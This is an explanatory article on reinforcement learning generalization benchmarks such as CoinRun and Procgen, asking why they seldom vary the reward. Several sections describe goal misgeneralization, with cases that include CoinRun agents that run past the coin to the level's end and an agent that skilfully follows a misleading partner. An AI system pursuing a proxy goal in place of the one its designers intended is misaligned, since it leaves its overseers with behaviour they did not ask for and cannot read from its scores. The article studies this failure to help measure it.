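# Why standard reinforcement learning generalization benchmarks rarely vary the goal or reward

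## What a reinforcement learning benchmark can change between training and test

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It acts in an *environment*, such as a game or a simulated robot. Researchers compare learning methods on shared collections of environments, called benchmarks, and many benchmarks now measure *generalization*, which is how well an agent does in versions of an environment that it did not meet in training. Most of these benchmarks change the layout of the levels, the visuals or the physics, but few change what the agent is rewarded for. A high score shows that the agent copes with new surroundings, but it may not show which goal the agent learned, because several goals can produce the same behaviour when the rewarded goal never varies.

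### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a distribution over starting states. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, the environment moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Training algorithms often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

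A *policy* assigns a probability to each action the agent can take in each state. In current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. The agent normally receives only the reward values, not the function that produces them, so any policy that collects those rewards satisfies the training objective.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built for research on generalization. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, and hitting one kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A later version of CoinRun is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite released with *Leveraging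 Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). In that version, the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so the undiscounted return of an episode is either 10 or 0.

That rule gives no reward for running right, jumping, or reaching the end of the level. It gives none for speed either, though discounting favours reaching the coin sooner. With the γ of 0.999 used in the 2018 experiments, a coin collected after 50 steps counts for about 95% of its value, and one collected after 500 steps for about 61%.

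### One game, many contexts

For years, researchers usually trained and tested an agent on the same environment, which made it hard to tell whether the agent had learned a skill or memorized a route. A benchmark for generalization needs a collection of different but related environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a collection as a *contextual MDP*. A *context* c determines one version of the environment, and can be a random seed, an ID number, or a list of physical parameters. Each episode has one context, drawn from a distribution p(c), which stays the same until the episode ends.

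Their contextual MDP is the tuple (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c)). C is the set of contexts, S′ the set of underlying states, O the set of possible observations, and φ the function that maps a state and a context to what the agent sees. The complete state is the pair (s′, c), which the reward function R, the transition function T and φ all take as input. The distribution over starting states, p(s′ | c), also depends on the context. Only the set of actions, A, stays the same in every context. When c is fixed, the result is an ordinary MDP, such as a single CoinRun level.

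So a context can set four things:

- **Starting state:** where everything stands when the episode begins. In CoinRun this covers the platforms, the obstacles and the coin.
- **Observation:** how the same state looks to the agent. The Distracting Control Suite, a set of control tasks, changes the colours of objects and the camera angle.
- **Dynamics:** what follows from an action. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, give the example of gravity and friction in a physics simulator.
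- **Reward:** the rule that turns steps into numbers. For a self-driving car the destination differs from trip to trip, and the reward differs with it.

Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying only the starting state and the observation. A Procgen seed sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, all together. A researcher can change the seed, but can't move the coin and keep the rest of the level the same without rewriting the generator.

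Whether the agent can see the context matters too. A CoinRun agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and never the seed, which does no harm because the image contains everything it needs. If the reward changed in a way the agent couldn't see, no single policy could do best under every version of the reward. That would conflict with what Irpan and Song call the principle of unchanged optimality, that one policy should be optimal in every training and test version of a benchmark.

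### The generalization gap

A benchmark needs two sets of contexts, C_train for learning and C_test for scoring. In the *zero-shot* setting, which is the one Kirk and colleagues survey, the agent gets no further training in the test contexts. The two sets may overlap: Procgen trains on a few hundred seeds and tests on the full distribution of seeds. If J(π, C) stands for the average return of a policy π over the contexts in a set C, the *generalization gap* is

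GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Irpan and Song had earlier defined the gap in much the same way, as the average return on a sample of contexts minus the average return on the whole distribution. Their contexts, too, could change the reward, transitions, starting state and observations, so the formalism allows the goal to vary, even though benchmark designers seldom choose to vary it.

A gap of zero between training and test returns proves little, because a policy can do equally badly on both. Suppose collecting a coin is worth 10 points, and an agent collects it in 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones. Its average returns are 9.5 and 7.0, so the gap is 2.5. A policy that presses buttons at random and reaches the coin in 3% of levels, old or new, averages 0.3 on both. Its gap is zero, which is better than the trained agent's. Kirk and colleagues make this point about random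 policies in general. Cobbe and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in some Procgen games, where the gap was small only because training and test scores were both poor.

A generalization gap of zero can also hide a real loss of skill if the test levels are easier than the training levels. And if the reward functions in training and test are not comparable, the size of the gap no longer means much, because the two returns were calculated under different rules. Kirk and colleagues recommend reading the gap alongside the test return.

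A small gap between training and test return is much better evidence of generalization when the return is also high, but it doesn't show which goal the agent learned. Suppose an agent ignores coins and runs to the right-hand end of every level as fast as it safely can. Because the coin is there in both the training and test levels, the agent touches it almost everywhere. Its return is close to 10 in both sets and its gap is close to zero, so neither number distinguishes it from an agent that looks for the coin.

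### Moving the coin does not change the reward function

The obvious remedy is to put the coin somewhere else in the test levels. In terms of contexts, this changes the starting state and leaves the reward function the same. CoinRun's reward function gives 10 for touching the coin and 0 otherwise, and the coin's position is part of the state, just as the character's is. If x is the character's position and k is the coin's, the reward is 10 if x = k after the step and 0 if not, whether k is at the far right or on a platform halfway along. Moving the coin changes only the value of k when the episode begins, so it is wrong, or at least confusing, to call it a change of reward.

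*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines levels separately from the reward function. A level fixes the distribution over starting states and the transition function. The reward function takes a state, an action and the next state as input, but not the level. The paper separates the two so that it can compare several goals in one otherwise fixed environment.

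The classification depends on how one writes down the state. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a common setting in which the designer names a target state g and the reward is 1 if s = g and 0 otherwise. Changing g therefore changes the reward function. One could also describe the coin as a target position that differs by level, and moving it would then count as a change of reward. Conversely, Irpan and Song point out that appending the context to the state merges a family of different transition functions into one universal function that takes the context as input. A family of reward functions can be merged in the same way.

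The mathematics alone therefore does not settle the matter, so a convention is needed. A sensible one is to ask whether a single sentence can state what earns reward in every level without mentioning any particular level. "Touching the coin" does this for CoinRun, wherever the coin is. The literature on moved coins treats the case the same way.

### Three changes that look alike

"Varying the goal" can mean changing the reward function, moving the rewarded object, or breaking a correlation between the goal and another feature that accompanied it in training. People switch between these meanings in papers and conversation, so examples help distinguish them.

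Jeen gives an example in which only the reward function changes. An agent that controls the temperature of a building trains with a set point of 22 °C and is then tested with a set point of 18 °C. The building and its physics stay the same. (Jeen contrasts this with an agent that moves from a residential building to an office with the set point still at 22 °C, where only the dynamics change.) If the agent keeps holding 22 °C, it is doing what its training rewarded, and it scores badly because nobody told it the set point had changed. It has not mistaken something else for its goal, since the test does not separate the goal from any feature that accompanied it in training. A benchmark that changes the reward has to give the agent some indication of the new goal, or the test is unfair.

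CoinRun-Platforms, a variant that Cobbe and colleagues published with the original CoinRun, moves the rewarded objects between levels. Each level has several coins at random places on its platforms. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting them all gives 9 more. The coins' positions vary as much across training levels as they do in the test levels, so reward is never tied to a fixed position at the end of a level, and the test has no such link to break.

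In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and tested them on levels with the coin at random reachable places. The agents generally ran on to the end of the level and ignored the coin. In the reverse of the thermostat example, the reward function stayed the same, still giving 10 for the coin, but the correlation between the coin and the end of the level was broken.

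A benchmark can break the correlation between a behaviour and reward without changing the rewarded objects. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order is random in each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. During training, a partner visits the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner is an excellent way to collect reward. At test time, a different partner visits them in an incorrect order. The reward rule stays the same, but following the partner is no longer a good way to collect reward.

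### The wrong goal, or no competence at all

When an experimenter breaks a correlation, the return can drop for two quite different reasons, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

The *intended goal* is what the reward function rewards. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns nearly the same return in training but not everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat both as reward functions, so a goal can be "collect as many keys as possible" as well as a place to reach. In their example, a mouse is in a maze with cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on that level cannot penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a *non-distinguishing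 level*. When the cheese is elsewhere, heading for the corner can earn less than heading for the cheese, and the level is a *distinguishing level*.

Several proxies may fit the same training levels, such as "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" in CoinRun. As long as the coin sits beside that wall, return alone is not enough to tell which of these an agent follows, if either.

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as an agent earning low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a reward other than the intended one. In a *capability failure*, the agent earns low reward because it no longer acts competently. Shah and colleagues showed both failures in the same agent. When they turned its view of the spheres upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a capability failure. When they gave it the misleading partner,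 it steered skilfully past obstacles and followed that partner, collecting negative reward throughout, which is goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization led to the lower reward, since an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

"Appearing to optimize" is a loose phrase, and Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. They compare two explanations of the agent's path through the environment, that it pursues some reward function or that it follows a fixed policy with no aim. If the first explains the path better on average and the test reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so for their games they only show that a plausible proxy goal fits the behaviour.

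Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the test environment, so the same behavior can be classified differently under the two definitions. Suppose a test level puts the coin on a ledge that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it never learned, and the agent runs smoothly past it to the end of the level. The agent may have misgeneralized its goal under the first definition, but under the second this is a capability failure. The second seems better for anyone who wants to know what the agent would have done with a coin within its reach. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the agent to represent or desire a goal.

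Both failures differ from what happens when the reward function is badly written, where the agent behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function can be correct, and the agent scores poorly on it.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that fail in new situations, which is a capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the test. An agent that did well in training must have pursued something that correlated with the reward there. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal, depending on what is easier for the network and training algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues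 expect the proxies that agents learn instead to rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or to provide their reward more often.

Standard benchmarks with procedurally generated levels can test an agent on many new levels, but they rarely separate the goal from the features that accompany it in training. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so apart from chance patterns in a small training set, whatever accompanies the goal in training also accompanies it at test. Ordinary CoinRun, for example, can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. It can reveal that an agent fails to handle new levels, but not that it learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

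## A count of 55 environments, and why the reward usually stays fixed

CoinRun is one game, and its fixed coin could be an unusual design choice. The best evidence on how common such designs are comes from a survey by Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published in a revised journal version in 2023. They listed 55 environments for testing zero-shot generalization, aiming to be "fairly exhaustive", and noted what varies between contexts in each one.

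| What varies between contexts | Environments | Share of the 55 | Environments where nothing else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 42 | 76% | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 53% | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 36% | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% | 1 |

Most of the environments vary several things at once, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100. (Kirk and colleagues put the number with several kinds of variation at 34. Together with the 20 that vary a single thing, that makes 54, so one of their totals must be off by one.)

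About a third of these environments vary the reward, slightly more than vary the dynamics. But every environment that varies the reward also varies the starting state. If an agent scores badly in one of them, the new goal or the new layout could be responsible, and the experimenter has to be able to hold the layout fixed to find out which.

Kirk and colleagues also mark ten environments that were not originally intended as zero-shot tests but could be adapted for that use. Seven of the ten vary the reward: Alchemy, CausalWorld, Jericho, MDP Playground, Meta-World, RLBench and TextWorld. By the survey's totals, only 13 of the 45 unmarked environments do. Some of the seven are suites of different tasks. Meta-World and RLBench, for example, include robot tasks such as opening a door and opening a drawer, and *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*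 (2025) notes that it is unclear how much structure such tasks share. An agent that has practised on doors and then fails with a drawer may lack the skill, so its failure is weak evidence of what goal it learned.

The count doesn't measure how often benchmarks separate the goal from the features that accompany it. For example, Procgen is among the 42 environments that vary the starting state, but its CoinRun game always puts the coin at the end of the level.

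The survey's scope also affects the numbers. Kirk and colleagues cover only zero-shot tests, which excludes most research in which the agent practises in the new situation before being scored. Reward changes fit more naturally in that research. Jeen, who calls cases where only the reward changes "task generalisation", observes that two of the main approaches to it usually need many episodes of experience with the new task, which a zero-shot test forbids. Reward variation is therefore probably rarer in zero-shot research than in reinforcement learning as a whole.

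Methods lean toward fixed rewards even more than environments do. Kirk and colleagues sorted roughly 70 techniques for improving generalization by the kind of variation researchers had tested them on, and only eight appear under reward. This excludes three general techniques, including dropout, that they list under every kind. Two of the eight, SHIFTT and TransferLangLfP, use large pretrained models to encode written instructions so that the agent can follow new ones. Another five, RL², SNAIL, VariBAD, BOReL and HyperX, learn to adapt from the agent's recent experience. The last is a version of MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. It did much better than earlier methods on Procgen, where each game keeps its goal, but its results were less impressive on Meta-World, where the goal changes.

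Seven of these eight methods let the policy find out the goal, either from an instruction or from experience. Irpan and Song explain why a policy needs this information.

### One policy that does best everywhere

Irpan and Song base their principle of unchanged optimality on a comparison with image classification. Flipping or brightening a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label. Since each picture has one correct label, a single function can in theory give the best answer for every picture, and therefore the best average over all of them. In reinforcement learning, a single policy may not be optimal everywhere, because two environments can look the same to the agent but call for different actions. The principle therefore requires that one policy be optimal in every version of a benchmark.

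Their main example of a violation is a simulated robot that cannot sense a change in gravity. A hidden change of reward causes the same trouble, and a toy example makes the arithmetic easy. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and takes one step, left or right. In context A, a step to the left earns 1 and a step to the right earns 0. In context B it is the other way round. The corridor looks identical in both, and each context comes up half the time. If the agent steps left with probability p, it earns p on average in A and 1 − p in B, so its average return is

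½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

The p cancels out, so every agent averages 0.5, whether it always goes left, tosses a coin or has trained for a billion steps. No policy is optimal in both environments, because A requires p = 1 and B requires p = 0. Now suppose an arrow on the wall points to the side with the reward. An agent that follows the arrow earns 1 in both A and B. The reward functions are the same as before, and only what the agent can see has changed. Irpan and Song's general repair, adding the context to the state, works in the same way.

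Without the arrow, the generalization gap becomes misleading. Suppose a researcher draws n training contexts at random and the agent learns the best policy for that sample. With n = 1, it learns the one rewarded direction, and its return is 1 in training but averages 0.5 over the full distribution, so the gap is 0.5. With n = 10, the best policy is to go in the direction rewarded in more of the ten contexts, and the average training return is about 0.62. With n = 100, it is about 0.54. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.12 to 0.04, so generalization appears to improve, but the test return stays at 0.5. Irpan and Song describe this pattern in general terms. With a small sample, the agent learns the best behaviour for a few of the environments, and as the sample grows, the conflicting optima pull the policy towards an average that performs poorly.

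There is always a policy that maximizes the average reward. If nine contexts in ten reward a step to the left, always going left earns an average of 0.9, and no policy that cannot see the arrow can beat that. Irpan and Song accept that such a policy may be enough in practice if the aim is to be robust rather than to do best in each environment. They worry partly about theory, since many analyses assume that the best policy for the training set is also the one the researcher wants.

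An agent with memory can do well without the arrow. Suppose it returns to the middle after each step and gets ten tries per episode, with the context fixed throughout. It can go left first, then keep going left if that was rewarded and switch to right if not. Its total reward is 10 in context A and 9 in context B, an average of 9.5, while a policy without memory still averages 5. Kirk and colleagues allow this in a zero-shot test, because a policy may use everything it has seen during the episode, including the rewards. The five adaptive methods in their survey can also use rewards this way. Strictly, the principle still fails, because the first step is a guess and no policy scores 10 in both contexts, but the loss is small when episodes are long.

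Some published benchmarks closely resemble the corridor. MDP Playground can change its reward function, but Kirk and colleagues point out that it has no method for describing the new reward to the agent. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which accompanies *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), changes the dynamics in the way the corridor changes the reward. In some of its environments, a factor of +1 or −1 flips the effect of the agent's actions, so the right way to control the system in one context is typically wrong in another.

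### The principle does not explain the fixed coin

The principle only partly explains why designers keep the reward fixed. CoinRun came out in 2018, a year before Irpan and Song stated the principle, so CoinRun's designers cannot have been following their paper. Irpan and Song say that people usually design such benchmarks by intuition, and they mention CoinRun's changing textures as a case where the best action happens to stay the same.

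Kirk and colleagues link the principle to the shortage of reward-varying benchmarks. They argue that it is much simpler, at least intuitively, to check that one policy remains optimal throughout when only the starting state or the observation changes, and that this check is often difficult or impossible when the reward changes. Their counts fit this argument, since changes in reward and dynamics are the hardest for an agent to see and are also the two least common kinds of variation. But they are also harder to build, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation matters more.

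Read strictly, the principle excludes only reward changes that alter the best action and that the agent cannot detect. A benchmark can change the goal in every episode if the agent also receives the new goal. The goal can be given in language, and all seven environments that Kirk and colleagues label as language-conditioned vary the reward.

Moving the coin in CoinRun does not even need that much, because "go to the coin" is an optimal policy wherever the coin is. If the agent can see the coin, moving it is like putting the arrow on the corridor wall: the information that the agent needs is in front of it. An agent that runs past a moved coin therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that no policy could have passed the test. (If the object starts out of sight, an agent has to search, and a search that is best on average will not be the shortest route in every level. But that is just as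 true of any maze with a hidden exit, and designers do not usually treat it as a reason to keep the exit in one place.)

The training levels never distinguished the coin from the right-hand end, which is a reasonable ground for calling the test unfair. It doesn't violate the principle, though, because the principle requires only that some policy be optimal everywhere. Irpan and Song stress that, even when their condition holds, some policies that maximize the average training return will not maximize the return over the full distribution. A benchmark that satisfies the principle therefore guarantees that a right policy exists, but not that training can distinguish it from other policies.

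A better explanation for the fixed coin may be an assumption that Irpan and Song make at the start, that training and test environments come from the same distribution. They borrow it from supervised learning, and Procgen's standard protocol also relies on it. A designer who follows it has no reason to move the coin only in the test levels. None of these researchers gives this as a reason for fixing the coin, so the connection is an inference. But the principle alone doesn't explain why the coin stays fixed in the test levels, since it would let a designer place coins anywhere in them.

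### Cost, scoring and borrowed methods

Kirk and colleagues state one practical reason, the work involved. Changing how a simulator draws or arranges its objects is generally easier than building one with adjustable physics. Varying the reward also requires deciding how to specify the goal so that one policy can still be optimal.

A second reward function may take only a line or two of code. Choosing a form in which to give the agent its goal takes more work. The simplest form is a target state, as in the tasks that Jeen describes, but not every goal is a place to reach. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the task could be finding the exit, patrolling the corridors, or avoiding traps. A target position could express only the first of these. A sentence could express all three, but then the agent has to learn what sentences mean.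 Kirk and colleagues expect a trade-off between goal descriptions that make training manageable and those that would be useful in the real world.

For real tasks, writing even one good reward function can be hard. Kirk and colleagues discuss learning it from human demonstrations instead, since showing a task is often quicker than specifying it. This adds a second generalization problem, because the learned reward function must generalize to new contexts before the policy can.

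The effort of adding goals is a good reason to keep their number small, but not to keep the rewarded object in one place, because Kirk and colleagues count rearranging objects among the easiest changes to make. Moving the coin in CoinRun would require editing the level generator, but not inventing a way to describe goals. Terminology can obscure this. Luo and colleagues divide a reinforcement learning problem into an *environment* (the states, the actions and the transition function) and a *task* (the reward function, the distribution over starting states, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode). Under their definitions, moving the coin gives the agent a new task, even though the rule for earning reward is unchanged.

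Varying the goal also makes generalization harder to score. Suppose one goal gives a reward of up to 10 per episode and another up to 2, and an agent trained on the first gets the maximum reward on both. Its generalization gap is 8, even though it generalized perfectly. If it had trained on the second goal and been tested on the first, the gap would be −8. Kirk and colleagues warn that in such cases the gap may be useful only for comparing algorithms.

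One remedy is to divide each return by the best return possible in that context, but this requires knowing the best return. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which agents pursue several objectives at once. It compares the set of trade-offs that a general agent achieves in a context with the best set achievable there, and a ratio of 1 means that the agent matches the best set. When the best set is unknown, the paper approximates it by training specialist agents separately in each context. This adds a good deal of training to a benchmark, and the paper's published dataset already draws on more than 1,700 cumulative days of baseline evaluations.

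The scoring problem can therefore be solved, though the solution is resource-intensive. Kirk and colleagues raise the problem only as a caution about the metric, so the idea that it discouraged designers from changing the reward is an inference. The explanation also seems weak, because the best possible return can differ between levels that share a reward function, for instance when one level contains more coins than another. The problem does not arise when a coin is moved, because the coin is worth 10 wherever it is.

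Researchers may also have kept the reward fixed because they took ideas from supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues write that supervised learning has inspired many methods for improving generalization, especially to changes in what the agent sees, because those are also the changes that matter in computer vision. They consider other kinds of variation equally important and less studied. Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations, shows this influence most clearly. Researchers tested all 11 augmentation methods listed in the survey on changes of observation, and two of them also on changes of starting state, but none on changes of dynamics or reward.

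This makes sense because augmentation relies on changes that keep the right answer the same. Recolouring an image from a game doesn't affect the best action, so the altered image can serve as an extra training example, but changing the goal usually changes the best action. Jeen describes a comparable trick for goals, usually called *hindsight experience replay*. It takes an old attempt, treats the place where the agent ended up as the goal, and rewards the attempt accordingly. But that only works for a policy that takes a goal as input, and such an input would serve no purpose in an image classifier.

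Kirk and colleagues state that the methods came from vision, but they do not claim that the methods shaped the benchmarks. Researchers could instead have adopted image techniques because the available benchmarks were full of changing images.

### When the goal really is the same

In some uses of reinforcement learning, the reward stays fixed because the task does. Robotics researchers often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot, which they call *sim-to-real transfer*. The simulator never matches reality exactly, so the dynamics, images and starting positions change while the task stays the same. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that must "grasp the cup" while the friction and visual textures change around it. Kirk and colleagues say the context "likely" has no effect on the reward in this setting, which they write as R((s′, c)) = R′(s′) for every state s′ and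 context c. They describe medical treatment in similar terms, with each patient as a context who responds differently to treatment and gives different measurements.

This is the most convincing reason for a fixed reward because it describes the situation in which people will use the policy. Self-driving cars are an exception, and Kirk and colleagues treat the car's goal as part of a context that the policy can observe.

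Even when the task is fixed, the features that accompany the goal can change. If the simulated cup always stands on the same corner of the table, a robot that learned to close its hand over that corner would score perfectly in the simulator but miss the cup in a kitchen where someone had put it by the sink. The usual defence is *domain randomization*, in which designers vary the simulator's settings widely in the hope that reality will fall within the range. By that logic, they should vary the cup's position too. Sim-to-real transfer is thus a reason both to keep rewarding the grasp and to keep moving the cup, but people tend to carry only the fixed reward over to benchmarks.

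### The call for new benchmarks, and the years since

Kirk and colleagues called reward-function variation "very under-studied" and recommended that researchers build benchmarks for it. They argued that future systems will probably take a goal or task as input, since training one general system for several related tasks is more efficient than training a separate system for each, and that such a system must handle goals it was not trained on. They asked for goals more complex than a target state, and for careful attention to the principle of unchanged optimality. They cited the two language methods, SHIFTT and TransferLangLfP, as good examples. They also thought that some of the new benchmarks would need only a new way of choosing training and test contexts in existing environments.

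All of this concerns whether an agent can pursue many goals. Another recommendation from Kirk and colleagues is more useful for finding out which goal an agent has learned. They argue against benchmarks in which a random seed decides everything, as it does in Procgen, and prefer a mixture in which a generator supplies variety and the researcher controls particular features. MiniHack, for example, lets a researcher specify an environment in a description language and leave the remaining details to a generator.

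With that control, an experimenter can link two features in training and unlink them at test time. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with physics. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies while friction stays at 1. The test then sets both to 0.5, values the agent has seen separately but never together. The same design would test for proxy goals if the two features were the position of the reward and a landmark that usually stands beside it. That application is an inference from their scheme, since their example concerns only the dynamics.

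Their count describes the field as it stood in the early 2020s, and no survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated it. Luo and colleagues come nearest in scale, with 2,183 papers and a core set of more than 200 environments. They classify environments along seven dimensions, including the number of agents, how much the agent can observe, and how often rewards arrive and where they come from. None of the seven covers what changes between training and test. Two other works classify methods instead of benchmarks. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups algorithms by the part of the decision process they alter, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a taxonomy of its subject without attempting a full survey. The conditional diffusion paper from 2025 briefly lists environments for testing generalization, grouped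 by what differs between them. It cites eight works for differences in the state, four for reward functions, four for transition functions and two for goals or tasks. This roughly matches the earlier pattern, but the list is a background paragraph in an appendix, not a systematic count.

Some individual benchmarks have begun to address changing goals. Teoh and colleagues adopt the survey's four kinds of variation and concentrate on starting states and dynamics, but they handle changing goals differently. Their reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as travel time and fuel use for a car. Training aims to produce a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, and a user whose priorities change picks a different policy from the set. No single policy has to be best everywhere, because the set only needs to contain a suitable policy for each combination of priorities.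 Teoh and colleagues argue that an agent trained on a single reward signal has no basis for adapting when that signal changes.

The 2021 survey by Kirk and colleagues listed no environment that varied only the reward. *Building2Building* (2026), a building-control benchmark with 6,000 simulated environments, comes closer to providing one. One of its four settings, called goal adaptation, changes the reward function while the building and its controls stay the same. The six tasks in this setting differ in such things as whether the reward penalizes energy consumption. The other settings vary the dynamics, the available controls, or the whole environment.

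## Procgen and CoinRun: new levels, same goal

Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 use *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed. CoinRun is the simplest to work through because its generator changes almost everything between the start and end of a level but keeps the start and end the same.

### How many levels an agent needs

To build a level, the CoinRun generator takes a seed and draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2³² seeds.

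The agent sees only the part of the level centred on the character, so the coin usually starts off screen. Until the coin appears, running right makes sense whether the agent has learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it can handle new ones. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, where practically every episode brought a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. They averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes, and ran the whole experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared two neural networks, a small one from earlier work on Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. These are the percentages of levels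 that the agents completed, for some of the training sets:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

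With 100 training levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only about two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between training and new levels under two percentage points, and the small one needed 16,000. Earlier work on transfer had used far fewer training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried methods from supervised learning, such as dropout and data augmentation. These improved results on new levels, and making the agent's actions more random helped even more. All of these methods address overfitting to the training levels.

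The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million of them. With the deeper network, it completed 98.1% of levels in training and 98.3% in the test, which is about as good as generalization gets on this benchmark. But the coin was at the far right in every level, so the 2 million levels contained no more evidence than the first 100 about whether the agent should pursue the coin or the end of the level.

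### Sixteen games and two protocols

OpenAI built 15 more games because a single game may not represent the difficulties that agents face, as it explained when announcing the suite in *Procgen Benchmark* (2019). Cobbe and colleagues recommend two settings for testing generalization in the suite. On the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. The easy setting, for researchers with less hardware, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps and takes about three hours. Both settings test the agent on the full distribution of levels. Kirk and colleagues describe the 200-level version as the standard protocol.

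OpenAI describes Procgen as a direct measure of how quickly an agent learns generalizable skills. Running right in CoinRun is such a skill because it carries over to new levels, but an agent can learn it quickly and still have the wrong goal.

The designers also expected good play to depend mainly on recognizing important objects on the screen and responding with the right movements. But when Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on blanked-out observations to set the bottom of their scoring scale, the blind policy scored about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun, which means it got the coin in roughly half the levels. The coin's fixed direction presumably helps. The blind score in Maze on the hard setting is also 4, though, probably because some mazes are only three squares wide, so these scores depend on how hard a game is as well as how predictable its goal is.

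The table below lists what earns reward in each game and where it is, based on Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions and the code's documentation, also titled *Procgen Benchmark*.

| Game | What earns reward | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin | The far right of every level |
| Ninja | A mushroom | The end of every level |
| Leaper | Reaching the finish line | Beyond the last lane of traffic or water |
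| Climber | Stars, with a bonus for collecting all | Near random platforms, and always one on the last platform |
| FruitBot | Fruit, with a bonus for finishing | Scattered along the course; the bonus is at the end |
| Maze | A piece of cheese | Varies, in a newly generated maze |
| Heist | A gem | Behind locks in a newly generated maze |
| Jumper | A carrot | Varies; an on-screen compass points to it |
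| CaveFlyer | Reaching a friendly starship, and destroying targets | Both vary, in newly generated caves |
| Miner | Diamonds, then the exit | Both vary |
| Chaser | Green orbs, with a bonus for collecting all | Around a newly generated maze |
| Dodgeball | A platform that unlocks after the player hits every enemy | A room whose walls and enemies vary |
| BigFish | Eating smaller fish, with a bonus for outgrowing all | Fish appear at varying places and times |
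| StarPilot | Shooting enemies | Enemies appear at varying times |
| Plunder | Hitting enemy ships | Ships appear at varying places and times |
| BossFight | Damaging a large enemy starship | On that ship; its attacks and the surrounding meteors vary |

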